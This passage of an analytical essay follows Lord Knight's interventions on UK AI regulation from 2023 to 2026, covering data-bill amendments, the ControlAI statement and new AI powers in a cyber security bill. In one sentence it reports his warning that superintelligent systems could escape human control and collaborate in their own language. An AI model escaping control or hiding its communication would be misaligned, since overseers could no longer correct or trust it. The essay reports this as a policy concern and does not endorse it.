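Three weeks later, at the competition bill's second reading, Knight explained the problem more fully. He said that even if Musk kept the data from his car, satellite and social media companies separate, Musk could train the same AI on all of it and gain an advantage nobody else could match. Knight thought Google's data raised the same issue. He asked for the CMA to be able to "go after" it, but wasn't sure the bill allowed this. His doubt was reasonable, because the CMA would designate a company for a particular digital activity, and Knight was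 worried about someone combining several.

National law can reach further than Camrose's answer implied. Earlier that afternoon, Baroness Penn, a Treasury minister, had told the House that Ofcom could fine online companies up to £18 million or 10% of their annual global turnover, as Hansard's *House of Lords* (2023) records. Camrose told the committee in January that the CMA would be able to impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover. A California company that wants to keep its British customers has to take such a law seriously. Parliament could, for instance, ban companies from combining British drivers' location records with their social media posts to train AI, and set a fine of that size.

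On 29 January, Knight cited one such case, a £27 million fine on Amazon for excessive surveillance of workers. He attributed the fine to the EU, but France's data protection regulator had imposed it on Amazon's French warehouse business.

Camrose had a stronger case if he meant that the UK could not break up Musk's holdings by itself. A British regulator would also struggle to check what an American company had used to train a model abroad. International agreement might help with that, but Camrose did not say what the government would ask other countries to agree to.

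## What has he asked of the Labour government since 2024?

Labour had promised binding rules on AI companies while in opposition. On 30 July 2024, less than four weeks after the party took office, Lord Knight asked in an oral question what plans the government had to regulate AI. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, by then a minister at DSIT, replied that it would legislate for "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, 2024). She said the government would also put the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a statutory footing, and would hold a public consultation first.

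In his follow-up, Knight asked about deepfakes that might sway elections, and whether ministers would regulate political advertising, as the Lords committee on democracy and digital technologies had recommended in 2020. Jones said that the Online Safety Act required social media platforms to remove illegal misinformation swiftly, including anything made with AI, and that the government was "still assessing the need for further legislation". She did not mention advertising, and the duty to remove illegal content does not cover misleading adverts that break no law.

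Viscount Camrose, now in opposition, thought Labour might regulate too much. He pointed to an "enormous difference" between AI investment in the UK and in the countries subject to the EU's AI Act, and said that Meta had just paused some AI training because the Act's rules were cumbersome and unclear. Jones answered that the EU had passed comprehensive legislation, whereas Labour wanted "highly targeted legislation" on the safety risks of the most powerful models. The distinction was reasonable, since most British businesses using AI would face no new rules, but Meta builds large models and might well have been one of the few companies that did.

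Camrose's comparison was also weak because the AI Act came into force two days after he spoke. It can't explain much of the gap in investment, although companies may have begun preparing for it earlier.

Lord Hannett, a Labour peer, asked for a timetable. Jones gave none, but she said there had been worrying cases of people "sacked by a computer" and hoped the next data bill would deal with some of them.

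### A white paper on the whole field

That bill, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, had its second reading in the Lords on 19 November 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024), Knight called it a good bill and an improvement on the two before it. But he asked ministers to "rediscover the joys of a White Paper" and explain in one document how the bill fitted with their other plans, including the AI action plan that the entrepreneur Matt Clifford was preparing for the government. He also repeated his call for a permanent committee of both Houses to monitor digital regulation, and said he was "fairly bored with making the case".

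He repeated the request for a white paper two days later, when the House debated the Communications and Digital Committee's report on large language models. The committee thought Conservative ministers had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety, and Knight agreed that the government needed a more positive vision. A white paper would have helped peers judge whether a gap in one bill was a mistake or was meant to be filled by another bill. But it would have taken months to write, and in the same speech he told ministers to act urgently.

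The vision he wanted included a "sovereign" language model, one that the UK controls, mainly for public services. He doubted that Britain could compete with the American companies at the frontier, given its limited computing power, energy, investment and access to markets since Brexit. He suggested building on existing models instead, using the public sector's unusually good data on health, culture and education. For example, the NHS might use British patient records to adapt a model that anyone can download. This would be much cheaper than training a frontier model from scratch, but the NHS would still depend on a foreign company for the next version. Knight also insisted that taxpayers should not pay for the data twice, first through their taxes and then when a company sells them a product made from it.

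He also wanted regulation to protect the creative industries, and commended proposals from an Australian parliamentary committee. According to Parallel Parliament, they included a 15% levy on platforms' online advertising, whose proceeds an independent body would distribute. Knight said the levy would raise about £500 million, two or three times what licensing deals were bringing in. He cited the scheme to encourage the House to be more ambitious, and did not ask ministers to copy it. The scheme was designed to pay for journalism, so it would not have given British novelists any say over whether AI companies trained models on their books.

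### Not imminent, but in need of rules

In the same speech, Knight agreed with the committee that an AI-triggered catastrophe was not imminent but said that it "needs a regulatory response". He said that AI could pose an extinction risk and that superintelligent systems, whose intellectual abilities exceed those of humans, would present far greater risks than any existing system. He compared such systems with medicine and defence, where governments already put guard-rails around development, and asked the minister whether flexible, risk-based rules should cover them.

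The comparison with medicine implies regulating the companies that build the models. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator that a medicine is safe before selling it, and no hospital could check that itself. The regulator knows roughly what a drug trial should measure, but nobody has built a superintelligent system, and experts disagree about which tests would show that one was safe. Knight did not say what the rules should require.

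He also did not say why a distant risk needs rules now. One reason is the speed of development, and he did note that AI systems' capabilities were growing rapidly. Parliament took years to pass the Online Safety Act, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger could easily act too late. But rules written early might target the wrong systems, which was the Conservative government's main reason for waiting.

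### His amendments to the data bill

Knight feared that the bill would entitle people subject to automated decisions only to a general explanation of how the algorithm worked, when someone rejected or dismissed by software needed to know why it had decided against them. For example, a general explanation might tell a job applicant that the software scores experience and qualifications, but not that it had marked her down for spending two years caring for a parent, which she could challenge if she knew.

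At committee stage that December he signed several of Lord Clement-Jones's amendments on the subject, and said he would have signed another on automated decisions at work but was too late. Civil society groups were telling him that the new version of Article 22 would weaken protection. He had made much the same complaint about the Conservative bill a year earlier.

He also asked how an employer was supposed to know whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement" if the answer depended on the case. An employer who guessed wrong might find out only when someone sued. This was a good point that businesses and trade unions could both make, because a vague test leaves the employer as uncertain as the worker. But if the law set a precise test, such as requiring a manager to spend five minutes on each file, some managers would meet it without reviewing the file.

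Knight supported a code of practice on children's data, citing the history of the national pupil database. He said the government of the time set it up in 2002 on the basis that the data would stay private and be used only for research, but the rules changed ten years later. About 2,500 data-sharing arrangements followed, including one for detecting benefit fraud. He added that a code would help school leaders as well as pupils, because 25,000 of those leaders were buying technology with very little independent advice. But he also worried that if Britain closed off its data altogether, schools would end up using AI developed with Chinese data.

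He also supported Baroness Owen, a Conservative, who wanted to make it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of someone without their consent. Sharing them was already illegal. Knight reminded ministers that this was an urgent commitment in Labour's manifesto and urged them to agree an amendment with her before the next stage. By June 2026 the government had criminalised tools designed to generate non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to Hansard.

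Copyright was a smaller part of what he said in committee. He mentioned the government's new consultation on copyright and AI while arguing that independent researchers should have access to technology companies' data. He said ministers had made transparency a core principle of the consultation and that researchers needed the same transparency.

### The ControlAI statement

Knight has also signed up to a campaign for the law that Labour promised. ControlAI, a campaign group, lists him among more than 100 parliamentarians who support its call for the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* argues that specialised AI, such as systems that advance science and medicine, boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Knight was less definite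 in November 2024, when he said that AI "could" pose an extinction risk.

Camrose is also on the list, as a former minister for AI. He resisted Knight's proposals for much of 2023 and 2024, but he could support the statement without changing his mind about them. He had objected to the breadth of the EU's law and to new duties on ordinary employers, whereas the statement concerns only the most powerful systems. The government he served in had accepted by February 2024 that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. ControlAI doesn't date the signatures, so it is unclear which man signed first, or whether either signed before Knight's speech on language models.

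The statement is short, and peers could support it while wanting quite different laws, such as compulsory testing before release or a ban on trying to build superintelligent AI. ControlAI has had lawyers draft a full bill, has presented it to Downing Street, and is looking for a member of either House to introduce it. Supporting the statement doesn't commit Knight to that bill.

### The call for "backbone"

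By June 2026 the government still had not introduced its AI bill. On 5 June the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a debate on AI's effect on human relationships and society, and Knight spoke second. He admitted that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped him summarise the philosophy in his speech. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had called for "a brake" on AI the day before, and Knight then endorsed that call.

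Knight said there was a "real risk" that companies would develop superintelligent systems that could escape human control, collaborate in their own language and threaten humanity's existence. He did not repeat his earlier statement that the danger was not imminent, but he gave no date for it.

He spent more of the speech on effects that were already visible. He said that a Male Allies UK survey of 1,000 boys aged 12 to 16 had found that 26% preferred the attention of an AI companion to real human connection, and he feared for a generation "in their bedrooms, spiralling into mental health crisis". The survey measured what boys said they preferred, which may differ from how they spend their time. Later in the debate, Clement-Jones quoted Ofcom figures showing that just over half of adults use generative AI, and that 12% of those users treat it as a friend or someone to talk to. That is about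 6% of all adults. Lord Markham, the Conservative spokesman, thought that AI companions might transform the lives of some isolated or neurodivergent people.

Knight predicted that software and robots would take over more screen-based jobs, production and services, and that the jobs left for people would depend on human contact and unusual, personal products. He said schools were preparing pupils badly for this by training them to "absorb content and produce predicted answers", which AI does better. He wanted a curriculum that taught empathy and judgment, most of which ministers could introduce without regulating AI.

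Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the government was funding AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. Knight had warned in December 2024 that poorer children might end up with machines instead of teachers. The scheme could have that result if schools use the tools to save money on teachers rather than to supplement them.

He ended by saying that the government and Parliament needed "backbone" to regulate AI. He advised ministers to put "our society, our cohesion and our children first", though some people might worry about the effect on a US trade deal. He didn't say which law he wanted or who should enforce it.

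Knight didn't explain why a trade deal was worth risking, but events in Washington had made the risk look smaller. In a debate the day before, Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, said that President Trump had just ordered developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor described the American scheme as voluntary. On either account, the White House could hardly object in principle to a British government testing the same models, although it might resent fines on American companies. Markham objected for a different reason. He feared "regulating ourselves into irrelevance" while countries with other values carried on.

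### From binding rules to the point of use

Lloyd told Knight and others that ministers had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. They had also taken powers to act quickly on children's use of chatbots, after a consultation that drew 100,000 responses. The rules on illegal content would not stop a companion app from encouraging a lonely teenager to talk to it all night, because that isn't illegal, but the powers over children's use might, depending on how ministers use them.

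Her policy on AI in general was sector-led regulation, which ministers now called regulation at the point of use. In July 2024, Jones had promised Knight that AI would be regulated at the point of development, with duties on the companies that build the models. The government had written to 19 regulators in January 2026, asking them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. The Conservatives had made a similar request to regulators two years earlier.

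Peers had asked the previous day why the promise had gone. According to Westminster Brief, the minister answered that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that regulators understand the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors. She said they also have different statutory objectives to balance. An energy regulator has to consider decarbonisation, for instance, so identical rules for every sector might serve none of them well. She wanted new powers for supervised trials, because some existing laws were written on the assumption that a human would always be in the vehicle or crewing the vessel.

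These are good reasons not to have a single rulebook for every use of AI, but much weaker reasons to drop the 2024 promise, which concerned only a handful of developers and would have left those regulators in place. The minister herself said that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. A bank's regulator can check how the bank uses a model to approve loans, but it can't do much about a model that helps criminals attack every bank at once.

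The government relied on the AI Security Institute to address that kind of danger. The institute had tested more than 30 models, and the minister said that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result. This is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because the companies co-operated without a law requiring it. But the institute was still a unit inside DSIT, without the statutory footing Labour had promised, and a company could have refused to co-operate without breaking the law.

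The government repeated the policy on 28 September 2026, in answer to a question about international regulation of superintelligent AI that Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, had tabled on 11 September. Lord Wood of Anfield said in a written answer in Hansard that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use, "enabling targeted action where required".

### New powers in a cyber security bill

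Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported early that September that ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from cyberattacks. The aim was to find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would come later, through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry.

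Critics thought the powers were broad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. This would regulate AI at the point of development, at least for cyber security, and would be much closer to the 2024 promise than anything else Labour had proposed in government.

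Smith accepted that the risks were real but objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament very little time to examine it. That is a fair complaint about powers of this size, and the white paper Knight had asked for would have allowed more scrutiny. Smith also warned that regulation was already delaying British access to new models, citing research that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no AI Act when those delays occurred, so they must have resulted from other laws or the companies' own commercial decisions. The higher EU figure does suggest that stricter rules may reduce access to new models, which would harm a country without a leading general-purpose model of its own.

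Knight's call for the government to show backbone came four months before the amendment, so it can't be counted as support for the amendment. The clause would also leave out most of what he had raised in June. Its power to investigate cyber incidents would not cover companion chatbots, hiring software or the school curriculum, and would cover superintelligent AI only where it threatened computer systems covered by the bill.

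The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and it reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), which covers that stage, doesn't mention the AI clause, so it doesn't show whether the two Houses have agreed to it. The bill is not yet law, and peers will consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.
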